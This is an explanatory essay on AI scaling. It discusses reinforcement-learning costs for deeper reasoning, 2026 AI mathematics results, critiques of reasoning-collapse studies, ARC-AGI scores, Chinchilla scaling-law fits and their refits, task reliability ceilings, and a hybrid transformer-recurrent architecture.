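Training on harder problems is another way to extend what a model can do. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training this takes. They generated logic puzzles in which a model gets a list of facts and rules and must decide which of four statements follows from them. A puzzle's depth, D, is the number of reasoning steps from the facts to the conclusion. For example, going from "Alice is a cat" to "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice is a vertebrate" takes two steps.

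They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. T is the number of training steps the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new puzzles. The measurements fit the formula

T = a · D^γ

where a is a constant and γ (gamma) determines how quickly the cost rises with depth. Doubling D multiplies T by 2^γ. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with increasingly expressive logics, meaning logics with more kinds of rule. Expressiveness here is a property of the puzzles and has nothing to do with the expressivity of transformers.

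| Rules allowed (each row adds to the one above) | γ for training steps | Steps needed when depth doubles | γ for compute (FLOP) | Compute needed when depth doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If-then | 1.05 | × 2.1 | 1.44 | × 2.7 |
| And | 1.67 | × 3.2 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| Not | 1.77 | × 3.4 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| Or | 2.11 | × 4.3 | 2.62 | × 6.1 |
| For all | 2.60 | × 6.1 | 3.12 | × 8.7 |

With the full logic, the model needed 98 steps for puzzles of depth up to 8 and 414 for depth up to 14. Compute rises faster than the number of steps because deeper puzzles also involve longer texts. It grows as depth to the power of 3.12, which is much slower than exponential growth, which fit the data less well. The formula has no ceiling, but doubling the depth a model can learn takes roughly ten times the compute.

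The training method changes the exponent γ. With the full logic, a curriculum, which begins with shallow puzzles and adds deeper ones as the model improves, lowered γ for steps from 2.60 to 2.30. With only if-then and "and" rules, γ was 1.33 with a curriculum, 1.70 with a uniform mix of depths and 2.36 when training used only the deepest puzzles.

None of the trained models learned to reason to arbitrary depth. With the full logic, even those trained on the deepest puzzles, up to 12 or 14 steps, did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth. The formula gives the amount of training needed for a separate model at each depth, rather than for one model that learns a method that always works.

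Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They repeated all the experiments only on an 8-billion-parameter model, where the exponents were slightly smaller, and some of them on a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer. They don't know whether the pattern holds for much larger models. Each fit uses only a few depths (from 4 to 14 with the full logic), so they present the formula as a description of the tested range, not a law for all depths. Most of the main curves come from a single run at each depth, and no theory explains the exponents.

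### What developers can change

A developer can fairly reply that these results concern guarantees, small models or fixed formats. Developers can change the format, add tools or add training data.

Parity is trivial for a model that can run Python. One short line of code counts the 1s, and the same line works for ten bits or ten million, so training only has to teach the model to write that line. This works best when the string is already in a file, because copying a long, repetitive string into a program is one of the operations that Kraus and colleagues identify as hard to generalize.

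Training data can also make up for size. After training on puzzles of depth up to 14, Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model got 40% right at depth 28. Of six larger models that hadn't trained on the puzzles, only Qwen3.5-397B, about a hundred times the size, matched it. The training also raised the small model's average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49% to 60%. The benchmark gains depended on the training method. In a comparison at depth 8, a copy that learned by imitating correct proofs reached 97% on the puzzles, but its benchmark average fell to 24%.

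The reply is therefore strong against the claim that failure at parity is a sign that progress is about to stop. It gives much weaker support to premise 2, which requires training to succeed on every task as compute grows. In these experiments, people already knew how to solve the problems, so they could write out the intermediate parities, label the parts of a formula, or generate endless puzzles with answers that a program could check. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to devise a value-change format for real-world problems, where nobody knows what the corresponding Turing machine would look like. Most of these remedies also change the method, so they don't count as gains from scaling.

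## What a demonstrated capability proves

A working example also shows that an ability is possible. If a trained model does a task, then suitable parameters exist, a training procedure found them, and somebody could pay for the compute. The theorems about Turing machines establish only that the parameters exist, but they do so for every computable task, whereas a demonstration covers only the task the model did.

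### Why one success counts for more than one failure

One success refutes the claim that no system of a given kind can do a task. It also shows that any ceiling must be at least as high as the level the model reached. It doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is, or whether the next model will be any better, because one result can't show how ability changes with compute.

A model's failure at a task tells us much less than a success, because it shows only that one set of parameters, with one prompt and one length limit, did not produce the right answer. Nobody can test every possible model, so establishing an architectural ceiling takes a theorem, such as the earlier one about finite precision and long sums. Repeated failures can still be evidence of a ceiling, especially if models keep improving at similar tasks but never at this one.

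### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n, as OpenAI (2026) explains. A suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

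In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This gain in the exponent is small, but it doesn't shrink as the number of points grows. The old construction relied on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

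The unit distance problem shows how a lower bound differs from a ceiling. Three mathematicians established a ceiling in 1984 by proving that the number of pairs of points one unit apart, among n points, can't grow faster than n^(4/3). The new construction raises the lower bound on the exponent to 1.014 but doesn't change the ceiling, so the true exponent could be anywhere from 1.014 to 1.333. Similarly, a demonstrated ability sets a lower bound on what AI can do but doesn't show where the ceiling is.

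The result refuted the claim that a general-purpose reasoning model can only repeat solutions people already have, or must get the main idea from a person. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explained that this didn't have to mean progress in research, because olympiad problems have known answers. Nobody knew the answer to Erdős's question, and most experts expected the opposite of what the model proved. OpenAI says it had neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor set it up to search through proof strategies. People were still involved. One researcher ran the model and two others verified the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

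OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the model's architecture. The model is probably a transformer, but the result strictly proves only that some AI system can do this, not that a transformer can.

The proof also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number it failed to solve. In *About FrontierMath*, the research organisation Epoch AI calls the mathematics results up to July 2026 an "existence proof" and offers its own fixed set of open problems as the missing "denominator". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, drew a similar distinction in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), which quotes him as finding the result "exciting in itself" rather than as a leading indicator.

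### The results that followed

More results came within months.

| Date | Result |
| --- | --- |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's model disproves the unit distance conjecture |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1939 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's model solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases results on 372 open problems |
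| November 2026 | An Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude |

Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the Jacobian counterexample by the next morning. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, quotes the organisations behind Lean and its main library as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

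These results also refute narrower claims of impossibility, such as the claim that AI can only find counterexamples, where a single object settles the question and a computer might find it by search. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a wider survey of 2026, found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

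djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that AI systems, or people working with them, had solved 32 of the top 100 in six months. This is evidence against the claim that AI only solves problems nobody cared about.

Other claims about AI's limits survive. Epoch AI observed in July that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that inventing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step further. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly show that AI has taken that step, because nobody can follow the proof yet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. A claim that survives may still be false. In January 2026 Litt put the best models at "about the level of a contest problem". *The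 Month AI Conquered Math*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, describes that remark as obsolete by May. It would have been a mistake to read the remark as a ceiling, because Litt was describing the models of the time.

### What a series adds

A series of dated results gives some idea of pace if there is something to compare it with. djbinder's 32 problems in six months outnumber all those solved from 1992 to 2025. The best single year in that period had four, so the new rate is sixteen times the previous record, and the problems on the list were not chosen for being easy.

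Raw totals are much less informative. The website Left to Solve, where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences and that some agents had proved a wrongly stated version of the problem. Totals from a curated list can mislead too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on one website between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier without anyone noticing.

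The pace of results is also a poor measure of how fast models are improving. Suppose that one model became good enough for research mathematics and nobody ever built a better one. People would still get new proofs for months by trying it on old problems. Something like this happened in October, when a single model produced all 372 results. Fields Medalist Terence Tao foresaw such a sweep in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, where he expected AI to work through thousands of conjectures within a few years and solve a few high-profile ones. Conversely, the 68 problems left on djbinder's list of 100 would run out in about 13 months at the current rate, and the count would then stop rising even if models were still improving.

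Results on the same problem at different dates are better evidence of improvement. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis (quasi-RH), and in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. But the second result came from another company's model, steered by a mathematician, so this comparison isn't clean either.

### Whether scale was the cause

Even a clear trend wouldn't show that scaling produced it, because only some of the changes developers may have made between the 2025 olympiad and the Riemann proof count as scaling. They may have trained larger models, lowered pretraining loss, improved reinforcement learning, allowed longer reasoning, or tried the models on more problems.

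The reported costs vary too much to single out inference compute as the explanation. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the model mostly worked from a single prompt. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set that includes Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. So most of the October results didn't depend on enormous spending per problem. They may well have depended on enormous spending on training, but we can't tell that from a list of solved problems.

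To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to train models of several sizes by the same method and test them on the same problems with the same amount of inference compute. OpenAI did a small part of this after the unit distance proof, when it measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. That tested the effect of longer thinking on one problem, which OpenAI picked because a model had already solved it.

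Data on the failures would also help. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems in October and reported results on about 9% of them. About 63% of those results were full solutions, so the rate of complete success was about 6%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company hasn't released data on which problems the model failed to solve. With that data, researchers could test a later model on the same problems. The failures wouldn't establish a ceiling, since people could try more than a few hours on one prompt.

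### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a well-known argument from failure, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used puzzles instead of published mathematics tests because models may have seen the tests in training, and because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

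| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 when n = 3 |
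| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time | Depends on the stacks |

A simulator checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size, which varied by model and puzzle. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

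Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to Claude Opus. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the three-person boat used in the test, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. The mistake is embarrassing, but it doesn't explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing with three pairs, a solvable case.

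Lawsen's argument about output length also only partly succeeds. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with 12 disks. But most models collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain unfinished lists, but not wrong moves.

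Small slips could account for much of the rest. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves five disks (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, eight disks (255 moves) in 8%, and ten disks (1,023 moves) in 0.003%. The accuracy curve looks like a collapse, though the model is equally good at every step. At 99.9% per move, the figures are 97%, 77% and 36%, so the collapse moves to larger puzzles even though no limit has been removed. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, and slips don't explain why the chains of thought became shorter.

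Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. A model can therefore fail to list the moves but still write a program that generates them. This doesn't prove that the model could work out the method itself, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

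The unit distance proof came less than a year later. It refutes the broad reading of Apple's result, that reasoning models can't sustain a long and original argument, but it is not evidence that any model can write out 32,767 moves without an error. Shojaee and colleagues' measurements of early 2025 models may be largely right, except for River Crossing, but it is a mistake to infer from them a barrier for the whole approach.

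### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and the score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had predicted that success would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration and memory. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded from the gap between people and machines on a preview of the test that AI systems lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence.

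By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi quotes in another post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The survey may have been right about the systems of early 2026, but it would have been a poor guide to those available that autumn.

A score near zero is especially weak evidence of a distant limit, because a model that almost understands the games can score the same as one that has no idea how they work. The earlier test ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warned that scores below 5% generally mean little. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the test in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%.

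The rise on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that scaling works either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when the software around it was adapted for OpenAI's models, which added about 30 points without changing the model's size. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games.

### How far a demonstration should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that AI progress will continue over the next few years and that it will flatten. Then a demonstration, D, arrives. Their new belief in continuation should be

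P(continue | D) = 0.5 · P(D | continue) / (0.5 · P(D | continue) + 0.5 · P(D | flatten))

If D is equally likely under continuation and flattening, the probability of continuation stays at 50%. This is common. For example, a proof that a finished model finds today would have appeared whether or not the next model is better. If D instead has a probability of 0.8 under continuation and 0.5 under flattening, the probability of continuation rises to 0.40/0.65, or about 62%.

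The same demonstration disproves the claim that no system can do the task. If the claim were true, the probability of seeing a system do the task would be zero, so the probability of the claim falls to zero, however high it was before.

Anyone who treats a demonstration as evidence of continued progress also has to treat its absence as evidence against continued progress. With the same numbers, a period without the demonstration has a probability of 0.2 if progress continues and 0.5 if it flattens, so belief in continuation should fall to about 29%.

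Each demonstration in this example multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A second would raise the belief to 72%, and 32 would give odds of about 3.4 million to one. That figure is absurd because the calculation wrongly assumes that the results are independent. Once a model has solved a few famous problems, it is likely to solve more whether or not progress is about to flatten, so further solutions should hardly change the forecast. A new model that solves problems its predecessor tried and failed to solve should change it more.

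## How prediction error falls as compute grows

Researchers have separated the effect of scale from the effect of better methods far more cleanly for prediction error than for problems solved. They trained hundreds of models of different sizes by the same method, measured each model's prediction error, and fitted the scaling laws to the results.

### What the loss measures

A model's loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and certainty gives 0. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text, measured in nats. A loss of 1.94 nats is about what a model would get if it were always choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

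Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If a document lists the results of a thousand coin flips, nobody can give the next result a better probability than 50%, so the best possible model will have an average loss of about 0.69 on those tokens. The irreducible loss is a perfect predictor's average loss on text in general. The rest of a model's loss is reducible.

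### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed the formula

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

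This formula has no floor, so its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that this can't be right, since language is partly unpredictable. They also found that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. Their recipe spent most new compute on larger models and little on data, so beyond about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They conjectured that transformers would reach their best possible performance at that point.

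Suleyman puts the leading models at more than 10^26 FLOP, which is over a hundred times past that point. The conjecture depended on a recipe that turned out to be wrong.

### A law with a floor

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more data. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and used the same training compute, on nearly every evaluation.

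They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.
- E is the irreducible loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of data. B and β play the same roles.

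The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches 1.69. The law people most often cite in support of continued scaling is therefore bounded, like the first of the three curves compared earlier.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the unpredictability of text itself, which would limit every predictor, not only transformers. But E is estimated by fitting a curve, so if transformers had some error that no amount of size or data could remove, E would include that error too. Nobody could separate the two using the curve alone.

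The floor also depends on the text and on how much of it the model is given. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) models the next token as increasingly predictable as the number of preceding tokens grows. The last page of a detective novel, for example, is easier to predict for someone who has read the rest. A longer context window can therefore lower the floor.

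Estimates of the floor are still uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte on 512-byte passages. The lowest loss it reports in that setting is 0.638, from Kimi-K2-Base, a Chinese open-weight model. The paper therefore uses both numbers as possible floors in its calculations. Kimi's loss is 7% reducible if the floor is 0.593 and not reducible at all if the floor is 0.638.

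### The price of halving the reducible loss

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion parameters, so N^0.34 is about 4,870 and the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D is 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a data term of 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94, of which about 0.25 is reducible.

Halving the size term requires increasing N by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 7.7. Halving the data term requires increasing D by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 11.9. Compute is proportional to N times D, so halving both terms requires about 91 times as much compute.

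*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a graph, refitted the same formula and got quite different constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term at 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
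| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Increase in parameters to halve the size term | 7.7× | 7.3× |
| Increase in data to halve the data term | 11.9× | 6.7× |
| Increase in compute to halve both | 91× | 49× |
| Loss afterwards | 1.81 | 1.90 |

The refit is probably more accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed, and they had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The 2022 constants also imply that the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and that their other two methods supported. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a summary of the refit, says that many results based on the old constants may need revising, including some of Epoch AI's own.

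Each exponent in the refit has a standard error of 0.02, and changing both by that much moves the 49-fold figure to anywhere from 40 to 61.

If compute grew fourfold each year, as Suleyman says it does at the leading laboratories, one halving would take about three years with either set of constants. The halving would also require 7 to 12 times as much text, which may be harder to find.

The two fits diverge as they go further from the data. The next table multiplies N and D equally.

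| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The gap between the columns more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.13. At 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.75. That is below the refit's floor, the loss it predicts with unlimited compute, by more than twice the floor's standard error. Yet both formulas were fitted to the same experiments, and on a graph of those experiments the unrounded 2022 curve looks almost as good as the refit. A formula can therefore fit well enough to help plan the next model and still predict the floor poorly.

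### Two meanings of diminishing returns

People use "diminishing returns" to mean either a pattern that the scaling laws predict or a failure of those laws.

The first meaning of "diminishing returns" is the slowdown built into the formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a developer balances model size and data optimally, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. With the refit's constants, the exponent is −0.178, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023. Kaplan and colleagues used the term in this sense when they wrote that power laws imply diminishing returns.

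The second meaning of "diminishing returns" is a loss higher than an extrapolation of the known power laws predicts. The blogger Gwern says in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that this is what the phrase really means.

Suppose a company trains a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute. The refit predicts the loss will fall from 1.97 to 1.92. If it does, returns have diminished in the first sense, but the law has held. If the loss is 1.95, returns have diminished in the second sense too, and the company has reason to look for a fault in its data or training. Either result could be reported as "only slightly better".

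Whether a result counts as a shortfall also depends on which scaling law it is compared with. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, a loss of 1.89 would match the refit exactly but would seriously disappoint someone using the 2022 constants, who would expect a lower loss.

The floor further slows the fall in total loss. On the 2022 constants, about a third of a loss of 2.5 is reducible, and ten times the compute cuts the total by about 10%. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula, which has no floor, predicts a similar cut, which may be why it worked so well for small models. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, ten times the compute cuts the total by only 4%. The 2022 formula predicts this smaller cut, so it is a shortfall only against the 2020 formula.

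### Where a fit stops holding

No theorem guarantees that a scaling law continues outside the range in which researchers measured it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between ranges. Chinchilla had over four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, so it was already an extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend within their own data. When they fitted separate lines to the small, medium and large training budgets, they got different projections.

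Some formulas can't hold everywhere. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) examines training a model further after its initial training, often after enlarging it. In its formula, the exponent for the second stage of training shrinks as the first stage gets longer. After a long enough first stage, the exponent would be negative, and more second-stage training would make the model worse. According to the paper, the formula should break down well before then.

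The loss of very large models reportedly falls more slowly than a power law predicts. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains this by splitting the loss into three parts. The first depends only on how highly the model ranks the correct token among all the candidates, and the other two depend on the probabilities it attaches to those ranks. Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, only the ranking part fell steadily as a power law. It makes up most of a small model's loss but a smaller share of a large model's, so the total loss falls more slowly than a power law as models grow.

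The evidence for this explanation is modest. On Wikipedia text, a power law accounted for 86% of the variation in the ranking part across all the models, compared with 84% for the ordinary loss. An ordinary floor would also make a pure power law bend in this way. The ranking part must have a floor too, because no model can consistently rank the correct outcome of a coin flip first.

An apparent break can also come from careless experiments. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, a range in which other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, they couldn't fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations a law was clear, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models. Good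 settings are rarer for small models, with 8% of combinations coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters and 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tunes the small models badly will get the wrong slope. Lourie and colleagues caution that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the tuning is good.

A bend in the curve isn't enough to identify its cause. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) discusses "broken" scaling laws, in which the loss follows one power law for a while and then changes to another. It cites work suggesting that plateaus may come from a poor training strategy rather than a fundamental limit.

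### Limits set by the task

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that each task has its own maximum, which he calls its reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

Here X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. For example, if there are eight equally likely outputs, H(Y) is three bits. A prompt that narrows them down to two removes two of those bits, so R* is 2/3. No model of any architecture or size can do better, because processing a prompt can't add information that the prompt doesn't contain.

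Majumdar separates missing information that the model could obtain from information that is permanently missing. For example, the model could ask which version of a program the user has installed, or look it up, but he counts the reader's taste as permanently missing. Arithmetic and formal proofs have an R* of 1, factual questions can reach 1 with enough context, and creative writing can't reach 1.

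The theorem is sound, but R* measures how well a model can match a particular target output, not how good the model's output is. A request for a poem about the sea has thousands of good answers and doesn't determine which one the reference poet wrote, so R* is low even though a model could write an excellent poem. A human poet would face the same ceiling. Majumdar avoids this problem for code by treating all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent.

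He then derives a scaling law:

L = max(A/N^α, B/D^β) + H(Y|X)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the prompt, and it corresponds to E. The main difference from Hoffmann and colleagues' law is that this one takes the larger of the two reducible terms instead of adding them. When model size is the bottleneck, more data therefore barely lowers the loss. If the terms were added, more data would still help a little, but scaling one resource alone has a limit there too. With the refit's constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.89, only 0.08 below Chinchilla's.

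The derivation needs strong assumptions. Majumdar assumes that the strengths of the statistical dependencies between tokens, averaged over tasks, follow a power law, and that the signal a model has to learn is spread over these dependencies according to another power law. He also assumes that a language model learns from data like kernel ridge regression, a much simpler statistical method, and that each pattern uses a specified share of the model's capacity. Since two power laws are already assumed, it is not very surprising that the loss follows one too.

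Majumdar also argues that errors spread further in poetry than in code, because every part of a poem depends on the rest, but his bounds don't establish this. Under his bound for poetry, the chance of an acceptable output falls exponentially with length, and his bound for code allows an exponential fall too.

For evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on public benchmarks. The top scores are nearly perfect on mathematics benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models, but on most writing benchmarks they have levelled off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but it could also reflect weaknesses in current models or graders. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the reliability ceiling directly and that he had to use proxies.

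### An architecture that changes the rate

Neither law specifies how its constants depend on the architecture. Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested this in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). They started from Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent layer. They kept the size and most of the training setup nearly the same.

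Attention is good at retrieving exact details from earlier tokens. A recurrent layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with every token, which works well for tasks such as tracking the five cups, but the memory is too small for a long list. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs, the transformer failed on long series of updates and the purely recurrent model failed on long lists. A hybrid of the two could handle both, even in combination. They also proved that a hybrid with enough blank tokens for working space can solve every problem in NC1, which a transformer that answers in one pass probably can't do.

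The hybrid also learned ordinary text faster. It reached the transformer's loss on web pages with 35% fewer training tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it matched the transformer's accuracy with 49% fewer tokens. After the main stage of pretraining, it scored lower than the transformer on code, 17.1 against 19.6, but a further stage of training on selected data closed that gap.

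To see whether the advantage would last, Merrill and colleagues trained both designs at seven sizes up to 1 billion parameters and fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to each. When they let all five constants vary, the uncertainty was too large to tell the designs apart. They then fixed both exponents at 0.22 and fitted the other three constants.

| Constant | Transformer | Hybrid | Clear difference? |
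| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (model size) | 71.8 | 70.1 | No |
| B (data) | 94.9 | 83.7 | Yes |
| E (floor) | – | – | No |

Because the exponent on D is only 0.22, matching a 12% reduction in B takes about 1.8 times as much data. From the full fit, Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid needs less data by a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 at 70 billion.

The projections are much less certain than the comparison at 7 billion parameters. At 10^22 FLOP, the formulas predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. For a transformer with 32 billion parameters, the formula predicted a loss of 2.05 and the real model achieved 2.02. That error is nearly as large as the predicted advantage. (It was also in the welcome direction, since the model did better than its scaling law.)

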